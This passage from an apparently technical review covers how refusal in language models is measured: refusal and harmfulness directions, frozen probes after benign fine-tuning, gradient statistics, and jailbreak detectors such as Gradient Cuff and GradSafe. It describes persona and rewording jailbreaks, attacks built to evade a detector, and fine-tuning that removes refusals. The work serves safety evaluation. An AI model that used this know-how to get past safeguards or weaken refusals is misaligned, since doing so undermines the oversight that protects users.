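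These results mean that a single direction can control refusal but still measure it unevenly. If the direction for hate-speech refusals has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the scoring direction, moving an activation one unit along the hate-speech direction raises the score by only half a unit. Two prompts that a model refuses equally firmly can then get different scores, and part of the spread across a mixed set of prompts will come from the choice of direction. Reporting each category separately reduces this problem.

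### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The token position affects what the score measures. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the request's last token with the template's last token. The model has processed the whole request by either position, but the paper reports that models refused far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that follow the request.

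To find out what each position encodes, Zhao and colleagues looked at requests that models had handled wrongly, which were harmful requests they answered and harmless requests they refused. They checked whether the activations for these requests were closer to the cluster for harmful requests that the model refused or the cluster for harmless requests that it answered. At the request's last token, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, and at the template's last token, they grouped by whether the model refused.

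The same subtraction of averages therefore gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests made the model refuse them, so Zhao and colleagues told the directions apart by asking the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

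The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because the refusal direction may simply make negative words more likely. When Zhao and colleagues added the direction after a harmful request, the answer changed from "Certainly" to "No". In a discussion of their work, they say that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and that it may produce refusal words without a true decision to decline.

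How much the refusal direction differs from the harmfulness direction also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and separated in the later layers. A refusal score taken from the middle of the network may therefore largely measure harmfulness.

Chua and colleagues compared harmfulness and refusal scores at layer 27 for successful attacks on the model. Prompts that assigned the model an unrestricted persona had high harmfulness scores but low refusal scores. Prompts that disguised the request by rewording it had low harmfulness scores, and the model complied with them despite their high refusal scores. A high refusal score therefore does not guarantee a refusal when the prompt is unlike those used to compute the refusal direction.

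### Frozen probes and the separation d′

When testers compare fine-tuned models, they can recompute the refusal direction for each one or keep the original direction from the reference model, the safety-trained model that the others were fine-tuned from. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) describes these as complementary analyses. Keeping the original direction shows whether activations have moved relative to the reference model, while recomputing it shows whether the direction itself has changed.

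A frozen probe follows the first approach. A probe is a simple classifier that calculates a score from a prompt's activation, usually as a weighted sum of its numbers. Researchers choose the weights so that harmful requests score higher than harmless ones in the reference model, and set a threshold between the two groups. They then apply the same weights and threshold to each fine-tuned model. A probe refitted to a fine-tuned model could detect harmfulness in a new form, even if the rest of the network no longer responded to it in that form.

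The separation d′ (pronounced "d prime") summarises how far apart the probe's scores are for the two groups:

d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation.

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number does not change d′.

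The AUROC is less useful here because it barely changes once the groups are far apart. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread, halving d′ from 6 to 3 lowers the AUROC only from above 0.9999 to 0.983. The AUROC also doesn't show whether the original threshold still works, since lowering every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

### A test on 138 fine-tuned models

The largest study of this kind is Cao, Lyu and colleagues' *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which is separate from Cao's work on personality traits. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data to see whether refusals weakened and, if so, whether the models could still internally distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

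Three of the training sets, Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, contain general or programming instructions with answers. The other two are GSM8K (mathematics word problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Cao and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 1,600 examples from each set, three times with different random seeds, which gave 120 models. They made another 18 by adjusting all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on the three instruction sets.

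They fitted probes for every layer of each reference model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, and tested them on another 288 of each. For each fine-tuned model, they calculated retention (its d′ divided by the reference model's) and took the median over most layers in the second half of the network. They counted refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests, including partial compliance, had risen by at least 10 percentage points. This happened in 84 of the 138 models.

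The table gives the range of results for each reference model. "Weakened" and "kept" refer to refusal.

| Model | Original compliance | Compliance, weakened | Retention at template's last token, kept | Retention at template's last token, weakened | Retention at request's last token, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.89–1.02 | 0.27–0.34 | 1.00–1.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 0.62–0.89 | 0.44–0.53 | 1.01–1.03 |
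| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 0.69–0.96 | 0.44–0.49 | 1.00–1.07 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% | 0.42–0.94 | 0.33–0.37 | 1.03–1.13 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% | 0.46–0.93 | 0.20–0.45 | 0.97–1.04 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% | 0.51–0.85 | 0.35–0.49 | 0.97–1.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.88–0.99 | 0.57–0.76 | 1.00–1.02 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.78–0.91 | 0.41–0.50 | 1.00–1.04 |
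| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% | none | 0.23–0.26 | 0.98–1.05 |
| Qwen3 8B, all weights | 3.1% | 40.6–70.8% | none | 0.32–0.41 | 1.02–1.07 |

At the request's last token, the frozen probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in every model (retention 0.97 to 1.13), even though one version of Ministral complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in models whose refusal had weakened and 0.87 in the others. In the models with weakened refusal, a median of 39% of harmful requests fell below the original threshold at this token, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token.

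With LoRA, three versions of a model trained on the same data with different seeds differed in compliance by a median of 5 percentage points and by up to 26. After three runs on Code-Alpaca, Qwen3 14B complied with 13.2%, 35.8% and 10.1% of harmful requests, so the first two runs passed the 10-point threshold for weakened refusal and the third did not. Runs fell on both sides of the threshold in 4 of the 40 combinations of model and data. In the Qwen3 14B example, retention at the template's last token was lower in the runs with higher compliance, at 0.48, 0.37 and 0.51 respectively.

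### Why the separation fell

Fine-tuning can lower d′ by bringing the two means closer together or by making the scores more spread out. Both happened at the template's last token. Where refusal had weakened, the gap between the means fell to a median of 0.53 times its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Together, these changes would leave

0.53 / 1.30 = 0.41

of the original d′. The measured median retention was 0.38. The two figures differ slightly because the ratio of two medians is generally not the median of the ratios. The smaller gap alone would have left 53% of the separation, and the larger spread alone 77%, so the gap contributed more.

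Cao and colleagues found that the spread grew because some harmful requests moved much further than others. For example, if a reference model's mean scores are 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group, d′ is 10. If fine-tuning lowers every harmful score by 0.5, the gap between the means halves and d′ falls to 5. If it instead lowers half of the harmful scores by 0.4 and the other half by 0.6, the gap is the same, but the pooled standard deviation rises to 0.12 and d′ falls to 4.1.

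The spread of the harmful requests' scores probably grew by more than the pooled factor of 1.30, because the pooled figure also includes the harmless requests, whose scores hardly moved. If the two groups started with equal spreads and the harmless requests' spread did not change, the harmful requests' spread grew by a factor of about 1.54.

Where the models kept refusing, the gap also shrank, to 0.74 times its original size, but a retention of 0.87 implies that the spread fell too, to about 0.85 times its original value. A change in spread therefore has to be read together with the gap, because refusal could weaken while the spread stayed the same if fine-tuning moved every harmful request equally far towards the harmless ones.

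### How closely the score follows compliance

Across all 138 models, those with larger rises in harmful compliance tended to retain less separation at the template's last token (Spearman correlation −0.87). Calculated separately for each reference model, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.93. At the request's last token, the two measures were almost unrelated (correlation 0.16).

Much of this correlation comes from the contrast between models whose refusals weakened and those whose refusals did not. Among models whose refusals weakened, retention can track compliance much less closely. For example, among the versions of Qwen3 8B trained with LoRA on instructions, the most compliant (33.7%) had a retention of 0.52 and the least compliant (23.3%) had 0.53, while several versions in between had lower retention than either. The relationship between retention and compliance also differs between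 models. Five versions of Gemma had a retention of only 0.42 to 0.50 although their compliance had risen by at most 8 points, while Qwen3 32B had 0.57 to 0.76 after rises of 11 to 20 points.

The score can also fall before behaviour has fully changed. Cao and colleagues tested one seed of each LoRA run partway through training. In the runs that eventually weakened refusal, median retention had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final 0.45. Compliance had risen by only 9 points by then, compared with 22 at the end.

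The relationship also holds for individual requests. On a scale where the reference model's harmless mean is 0 and its harmful mean is 1, the harmful requests that a fine-tuned model complied with had a median position of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. The fine-tuned model's score distinguished the two groups with a median AUROC of 0.70 to 0.96, depending on the model. The reference model's score for the same requests gave only 0.45 to 0.68, so most of the requests that the fine-tuned model began complying with had not looked borderline in the reference model.

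No single position separates refusal from compliance. After training on Alpaca, Llama 3.1 8B answered a request to explain how to rob a bank, and the position of that request had fallen from 1.02 to 0.52. The model still refused a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria, even though the position of that request had fallen further, from 0.97 to 0.30.

### How the choice of probe and prompts affects the result

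Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with other probes and prompts. The table gives median retention.

| Measurement | Request, weakened | Request, kept | Template, weakened | Template, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Linear probe refitted to each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Matched prompts from XSTest | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
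| Requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Refitting the probe recovered only some of the lost separation at the template's last token. Fine-tuning therefore both changed how the activations encode the information and reduced the separation that a linear probe can find. Asif and Amiri also report that after they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on just ten harmful examples, its activations moved away from the original refusal directions, and the recomputed directions drifted from the original ones.

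The length probe is a useful control because a request's length has nothing to do with its harmfulness. Its separation also fell at the template's last token, so fine-tuning changes this position in general. But within each of the eight reference models, the harmfulness probe retained less of its separation in every version with weakened refusal than in any version without. The length probe showed this pattern in only two of the eight.

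The results on XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with similarly worded unsafe ones, are a reason for caution. The overall difference at the template's last token is much smaller there, at 0.80 against 0.96. For Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, median retention was slightly higher where refusal had weakened. The main test took its harmful and harmless requests from different collections, so the probes may have used differences between those collections as well as harmfulness. The probes were less accurate on requests from new sources, even in the reference models.

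A probe can also separate harmful from harmless prompts in a model that has had no safety training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 in three such base models, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in their safety-trained versions. A classifier that only counted words reached about 0.84. When they fine-tuned six safety-trained models on 100 harmful examples each, refusals fell almost to zero, but frozen probes still had AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.995. Accuracy at the original threshold, however, dropped to 60% or less in 49 of 72 measurements.

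Good separation after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model is still safe. It shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model's refusals may not depend on it. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position, and it is unknown whether the change at the template's last token causes the weaker refusals or only accompanies them.

### Choosing the layer and position

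The best layer and token position for measuring refusal differ between models. Joad and colleagues selected layer 20 and the second-to-last token for Gemma 2 9B, but layer 14 and the last token for Qwen 7B. For Llama 3 8B, they used layer 16 to add the refusal direction and layer 12, at an earlier token, to remove it. In Cao and colleagues' study, the models with weakened refusal began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, depending on the reference model, so a tester who measures an earlier layer could miss the change.

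Testers therefore need to fix the layer, position and probe before comparing the fine-tuned versions of a reference model. If they choose the layer that best separates safe versions from unsafe ones, they should test that layer on versions they didn't use to choose it, because one of the dozens of layers may separate the original set well by chance. The direction also depends on which prompts go into the averages, and this source of error matters for the Refusal Alignment Score, discussed later.

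Models that reason before answering are harder to test in this way, because the first token after the template begins the reasoning, not the answer. Cao and colleagues tried their method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B but left the model out of their main results. After fine-tuning on instructions, the model almost stopped writing its reasoning, so a change in compliance could reflect the missing reasoning as well as weaker refusal. Retention at the template's last token fell to between 0.60 and 0.70, but that token comes before the reasoning, which can still change whether the final answer is a refusal.

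## Gradient statistics across a prompt set

Output scores and activations show how strongly a model leans towards refusing a prompt. A gradient shows how fast this leaning would change if the prompt or the weights changed slightly. A tester can compute a gradient for each prompt and compare the gradients' sizes and directions, but the comparison is easy to misread because a gradient's size depends on several things.

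### Gradients with respect to the input and the weights

Before a model processes a prompt, it replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The input gradient measures how fast the refusal margin or the loss would change with a slight change to each of these numbers, if the weights stayed fixed. It only roughly predicts the effect of rewording the prompt, because replacing a word changes the embedding by a large amount.

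The weight gradient concerns training. Suppose a developer trains the model on example j, taking one small step with learning rate η. The refusal margin of another prompt i then changes by about

−η ∇m_i · g_j,

where ∇m_i is the weight gradient of prompt i's margin, g_j is the gradient of the loss on example j, and the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The directions of the gradients therefore matter as much as their sizes. If the two are at right angles, training on j has almost no immediate effect on i.

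This approximation is weak for steps of realistic size. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested it on two Llama 2 models and a Gemma model in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They took one step along the average gradient of 200 harmful requests paired with refusals, and predicted how the margins of 200 harmless but risky-sounding prompts would change. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.24 to 0.37.

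### What the size of a gradient measures

In the simplest case, the model either refuses or complies. Let p be the probability of refusing, so that p = 1/(1 + e^−m) for a margin m. The derivative of p with respect to m is p(1 − p). The loss is −log p if the target answer is a refusal and −log(1 − p) if it is compliance. By the chain rule,

gradient of the loss on refusing = −(1/p) × p(1 − p) ∇m = −(1 − p) ∇m

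gradient of the loss on complying = (1/(1 − p)) × p(1 − p) ∇m = p ∇m.

Both formulas hold for input gradients and for weight gradients. The size of the refusal gradient is 1 − p times the length of ∇m. The first factor is small when the model is very likely to refuse, and the second measures how sensitive the margin is. A small refusal gradient can therefore mean a high probability of refusal, an insensitive margin or both.

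If four prompts have refusal probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60, and ∇m has a length of 1 for each, their refusal gradients have sizes of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.40. The sizes have a mean of 0.1075 and a standard deviation of 0.169, so their coefficient of variation (CV) is 1.57. The table compares this set with others of equal sensitivity.

| Refusal probabilities | Sizes of the refusal gradients | CV | CV if the target is compliance | Average chance of complying |
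|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.40 | 1.57 | 0.19 | 10.8% |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 20.5% |
| 0.99, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.01, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 30.3% |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 99% |

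The CV is zero both for a model that refuses all four prompts 99% of the time and for one that complies with all four 99% of the time. As a model moves from the first state to the second, the CV jumps when one refusal weakens and then falls as the others weaken, even though the model is becoming less safe throughout. The CV also depends on the target answer. For the second set, it is 1.57 if the target is a refusal and 0.19 if it is compliance.

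Unequal sensitivity can produce the same figures. If the model refuses all four prompts with probability 0.99, but the fourth margin is 40 times as sensitive as the others, the refusal gradients again have sizes of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.40. The average chance of complying is then 1% instead of 10.8%.

A tester can separate the two influences by computing the gradient for both targets. Subtracting the refusal gradient from the compliance gradient gives p∇m + (1 − p)∇m, which equals ∇m, the sensitivity alone. This also works for complete answers if the margin is the log-probability of a fixed refusal minus that of a fixed compliant answer, as Chen and colleagues define it.

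### Gradient Cuff: the slope of the refusal rate

Researchers first used these gradients to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, defined the refusal loss of a prompt as the probability that the model does not refuse it, which is 1 − p. They estimated its input gradient by sampling answers, because a count of refusals has no gradient that a computer can calculate directly. The method has four steps:

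1. Sample ten answers to the prompt, and reject the prompt if more than half of them contain a refusal phrase.
2. Otherwise, add the same small random shift to the embedding of every token and sample ten more answers. Do this for ten different shifts.
3. For each shift, divide the change in the share of non-refusals by the step size of 0.02 and multiply the result by the shift's direction. The sum over the ten shifts is the estimated gradient.
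4. Reject the prompt if the length of this gradient exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set on ordinary prompts so that the method rejects about 5% of them at most.

The method needs up to 110 answers per prompt. Hu and colleagues tested it on 100 harmful requests disguised by six kinds of attack. For Llama 2 7B, counting refusals in the first ten answers caught 69.8% of the jailbreaks, and adding the gradient raised this to 88.3%. The share of benign prompts rejected rose from 1.2% to 2.2%. For Vicuna 7B, a model with weaker safety training, the detection rate rose from 29.6% to 74.3% and the share of benign prompts rejected rose from 0.8% to 3.4%. Of three attacks redesigned to evade the defence, one cut the detection rate on Vicuna from 69.4% to 35.6%, and the other two made little difference.

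The method may work partly because it detects inconsistent answers. In the simple two-answer case, the gradient of 1 − p is −p(1 − p)∇m, which is largest when the model refuses half the time and close to zero when it nearly always refuses or nearly always complies. Random sampling adds to this effect. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time and the shifts make no difference. The share of refusals in ten answers has a standard deviation of 0.145, so two shares typically differ by about 0.2, and dividing by 0.02 gives an apparent slope of about 10. If the model never refuses a prompt, the apparent slope is zero. Hu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with more answers and more shifts, but with ten of each it can be large. A high reading can therefore come from mixed answers to the original prompt, which a tester could measure with less computation by repeating that prompt.

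### GradSafe: comparing gradients with an unsafe reference

In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) also tried to detect unsafe prompts, but they used the direction of weight gradients. They paired each prompt with the one-word answer "Sure" and computed the gradient of the loss on that answer in Llama 2 7B. They expected that training a safety-trained model to answer "Sure" would change similar weights across unsafe prompts, but different weights for safe ones.

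They used only two unsafe and two safe reference prompts to find those weights. They split every gradient matrix into its rows and columns, about 2.5 million slices, and averaged the two unsafe gradients to get a reference for each slice. They kept the roughly 8% of slices where the unsafe prompts' average cosine similarity to this reference was more than 1 higher than the safe prompts'. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradient and the reference over these slices.

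Xie and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of unsafe prompts in the test, which is 0.44 for XSTest. On XSTest, GradSafe scored 0.936, compared with 0.889 for Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 trained to detect unsafe content. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, GradSafe scored 0.755 and Llama Guard scored 0.635.

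Several of their control tests matter to anyone who compares gradients over a set of prompts:

- Using the whole gradient instead of the selected slices lowered the ToxicChat score from 0.755 to 0.633, so the choice of weights affects the result.
- On XSTest, the target "I'm Sorry" scored 0.914, nearly as high as "Sure", but "I" scored only 0.687. The simple formulas predict this pattern. The gradients for refusing and complying point in exactly opposite directions, so the cosine between two prompts is the same for either target, while "I" can begin both kinds of answer.
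- When they drew the two unsafe reference prompts at random from a pool of ten, the XSTest score averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042. Varying the safe reference prompts changed it by only about 0.002.
- The pretrained version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, scored 0.574 on XSTest.

The last result is the study's only comparison between models. It suggests that chat training, which includes safety training, creates the gradient pattern. But it compares only two models, and they differ in far more than safety. It also does not show that the score would fall gradually as fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals. The frozen activation probes are a reason to doubt that it would, since they worked just as well at the request's last token after refusals had weakened.

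### Whether refusal gradients share a few directions

If refusal gradients for different prompts point in similar directions, training on one refusal should strengthen many others. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports such an effect. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%. Training it afterward on a single request about bypassing security checks, paired with a short refusal, lowered the rate to zero. For Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, one example lowered the rate from nearly 99% to slightly below the original levels of 23.6% and 12.1%, respectively.

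To explain this, they applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to the gradient. SVD splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value σ, which measures how much of the matrix lies along that direction. The cumulative energy ratio is the share that the k largest account for:

CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (sum of all σ²).

The top 20 directions in a layer's weight matrix accounted for 86% of the energy in one safety example's gradient in Llama 2 7B, and for 92% to 95% in three newer models. Such a matrix typically has thousands of directions, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety gradient is low-rank, meaning it lies almost entirely in a few of them.

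This result concerns a single example, and part of it follows from how networks compute gradients. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a layer's weight gradient is a sum with one term per token, and each term has rank one. A text of 100 tokens can therefore produce at most 100 nonzero singular values, whatever it is about. Zhang and colleagues report ratios only for safety examples, so they do not show how much lower the figure would be for an ordinary answer of the same length.

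They also compared the gradient of a single example with the average gradient of 256 safety examples. Their overlap measure is 1 if the directions of one gradient all lie within the space covered by the other, and 0 if the two are at right angles. Three generally worded examples had overlaps of 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the models. In Llama 2, their overlaps were 0.84, 0.85 and 0.75.

These apparently high figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Two random sets of directions have an expected overlap equal to the size of the larger set divided by the total number of dimensions. The 256 examples contain thousands of tokens, so their average gradient may cover most of the space. If it covered 3,500 of 4,096 dimensions, a random gradient would have an overlap of about 0.85 with it. This is a real possibility because Zhang and colleagues' formula uses the full rank of each gradient.

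Their training results also show that some safety examples work better than others. One version of Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 95.2%. Training it on one of the general examples lowered the rate to between 0 and 0.3%. Training it instead on a single refusal about illegal activity lowered the rate to 0.6%, compared with 12.4% for one about hate or violence and 16.4% for one about malware.

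### How much of the similarity comes from the wording of refusals

Refusals tend to use the same words, so their gradients may be alike even if the prompts have nothing in common. Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B. They put the gradients of 200 prompts in a matrix, one row per prompt, and applied SVD, which measures similarity across the whole set directly. They did this for harmful requests with refusals, benign requests with the same 200 refusals in random order, and the same benign requests with helpful answers. The table gives the share of energy in the top ten directions, before and after they subtracted each group's average gradient.

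| Prompts and target answers | Share in the top ten directions | Share after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, refusals | 78% | 59% |
| Benign requests, refusals | 57% | 32% |
| Benign requests, helpful answers | 29% | 24% |

Changing only the answers raised the share for benign requests from 29% to 57%. That is more than half the difference between the bottom and top rows, so shared wording explains much of the similarity. Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to an interaction between harmful prompts and refusals. Another explanation is that the harmful requests resembled each other more than the benign ones did. A fourth group, harmful requests with helpful answers, would help distinguish these two explanations.

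Chen and colleagues also tested whether the shared directions matter in training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmful, benign and risky-sounding harmless requests, and removed the top ten refusal directions from the gradients of the risky-sounding ones. Across five tests, the model answered an average of 87.4% of such prompts, compared with 85.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Removing only the average harmful gradient gave 86.2%. The directions therefore seem to have a small effect on unwarranted refusals.

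### Gradients that separate sets of examples

Prompts can have different gradients even when the target answers are identical. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared two sets of programming examples with the same insecure code as the answer. In one set the user asked for code in the ordinary way, and in the other the user said they wanted insecure code for teaching or research. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on the first set, but not the second, made models behave harmfully on unrelated subjects.

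Giordani computed each example's gradient with respect to the output weights of the last attention layer in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. He then subtracted a mean from the gradients and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. Gradients from the same set were often similar, while gradients from different sets were often at right angles or opposed. Giordani infers that the model responds to the user's apparent intent as well as to the code, but does not present this as proof of what causes the harmful behaviour.

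Centring can exaggerate such a contrast. The gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so training on either would have nearly the same effect. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. If Giordani's mean covers both sets together, centring could have produced some of the apparent opposition. Reporting the cosines with and without centring would show whether it did.

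*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the average gradient of a user's training data with that of a set of safety examples. The cosine similarity was 0.02 when none of the user's data was harmful. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, −0.09 when half was and −0.16 when all of it was. These values are small on a scale from −1 to 1, but random directions in a space with millions of dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of 0.001 or less in magnitude.

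The strongest evidence that gradient directions carry information about safety comes from Reddy and colleagues, who traced unsafe answers to training examples with similar gradients. To make this practical, they used only the last four blocks of layers and compressed the gradient of each weight matrix to 64 numbers. In their first test, they collected harmful answers to non-programming questions from models fine-tuned on insecure code. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. The scores separated the two kinds of code with an AUROC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

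They then applied the method to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. The table shows how often an attack that adds an optimised string of characters succeeded against models trained on each version of the data.

| Model | All the data | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradient similarity |
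|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge's ratings of the examples' content made almost no difference, so the gradients contained information that the text did not reveal. Reddy and colleagues retrained the models and measured the outcome, which is better evidence than a correlation. Their result shows that gradients can rank training examples by their effect on safety, but not whether gradients can rank models.

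### A procedure for measuring a prompt set

No standard procedure exists for reporting gradients over a set of prompts, but these studies suggest one.

1. **Fix the target answers.** Use one short refusal and one short compliant answer for every prompt and every model. If each prompt has its own refusal, differences in wording will affect the gradients. Check that the model does use the chosen refusal.

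2. **Normalise for length.** A loss added up over tokens tends to grow with the length of the answer, so most studies divide by the number of tokens. This does not make answers of different lengths fully comparable. Once a refusal has begun, the remaining words are often easy to predict and add little to the gradient. If only the first token contributes, with a gradient of size 0.4, the average is 0.1 for a four-token answer and 0.02 for a 20-token one. Targets of the same length avoid the problem.

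3. **Choose the weights.** The full gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, or 2.8 terabytes for 200 prompts. Testers therefore use some of the layers or a compressed version. As with activations, they should fix this choice before comparing models. They should also differentiate with respect to the model's ordinary weight matrices and not the LoRA matrices A and B. LoRA normally starts with B at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero as well, whatever the prompt.

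4. **Report the sizes.** Give the median and quantiles of the refusal gradient's length, together with the refusal probabilities. Report the length of ∇m separately, so that readers can distinguish a confident refusal from an insensitive margin.

5. **Report the pairwise cosines.** For 200 prompts there are 19,900 pairs. Summarise them separately for pairs of harmful requests, pairs of benign requests and mixed pairs, with and without centring. Benign requests paired with the same refusal are a useful baseline, because they show how much similarity the wording alone produces.

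6. **Report the effective rank.** *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) defines this, for a set of activation probes, as the smallest number of directions that hold a chosen share of the energy, such as 95%. The same formula works for gradients.

The effective rank is misleading unless the tester first scales every gradient to the same length. Suppose the four refusal gradients, with lengths 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.40, are all at right angles, so the prompts have nothing in common. The largest gradient still holds 99.8% of the energy, which gives an effective rank of 1 at the 95% level. After scaling, each holds 25% and the effective rank is 4. Scaling also saves work because the squared singular values of the scaled gradients are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise cosines, so the tester can calculate them from a 200 by 200 table without keeping the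 gradients.

Cosines and effective rank can also give different impressions of how similar the gradients are. If the gradients for 200 prompts all have pairwise cosines of 0.5, one shared direction holds just over half of the energy, but it takes 120 directions to reach 80%. A single similarity figure would miss either the shared direction or the variation around it.

Predictions and outcomes agreed only weakly in the test by Chen and colleagues. A tester who wants to use these statistics to predict the effects of fine-tuning should therefore also take a few real training steps and measure how the margins change.

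### The coefficient of variation as a score for models

No published study appears to validate the coefficient of variation of refusal gradients as a measure of a model's safety or consistency, although it would conveniently reduce a whole prompt set to one number. Gradient Cuff and GradSafe use gradients to score prompts, and Reddy and colleagues use them to score training examples. *RAS* (2026) proposes a score for whole models, but it uses activations instead of gradients.

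A validation study would need many fine-tuned versions of one reference model, with the same prompts and target answers for each, and a separate measurement of how often each version complies. It would also have to show that the CV predicts compliance better than the average refusal margin, which takes much less compute. This may be difficult because, in the four-prompt sets, the CV first rises and then falls as refusals weaken one after another, so a value of 0.5 could come from a slightly damaged model or a severely damaged one.

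The CV also depends on the number of prompts. Gradient lengths are never negative, which avoids the near-zero means that affect margins, but for n prompts the CV cannot exceed √(n − 1), which is 1.73 for four prompts and 14.1 for 200. In a large set, a few prompts with very large gradients can dominate the CV, and the tester would learn more by reading those prompts than by comparing CVs.

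## Whether high variability means brittle safety

A tester who finds that refusal margins differ widely between prompts, or that many labels flip, may conclude that the model's safety is brittle. Brittleness can mean that refusals fail after a small change to the prompt, to the activations or to the weights, and evidence about one of these does not settle the others. Developers who plan to fine-tune a model care most about the weights. To get from a measured spread to a conclusion about weights, a tester has to accept four premises:

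1. The spread comes from the model, not from the judge or from random sampling.
2. Prompts with weak refusal signals are close to a change of answer.
3. Those prompts therefore flip when a user rewords them slightly.
4. A model with many such prompts also loses safety more easily when its weights change.

### Whether the spread comes from the model

Random sampling and judging errors can both create apparent variability, as Larsen's results showed. Greedy decoding on fixed hardware removes the random sampling. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used this setup to compare three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with quantised copies of themselves. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which adds a small rounding error.

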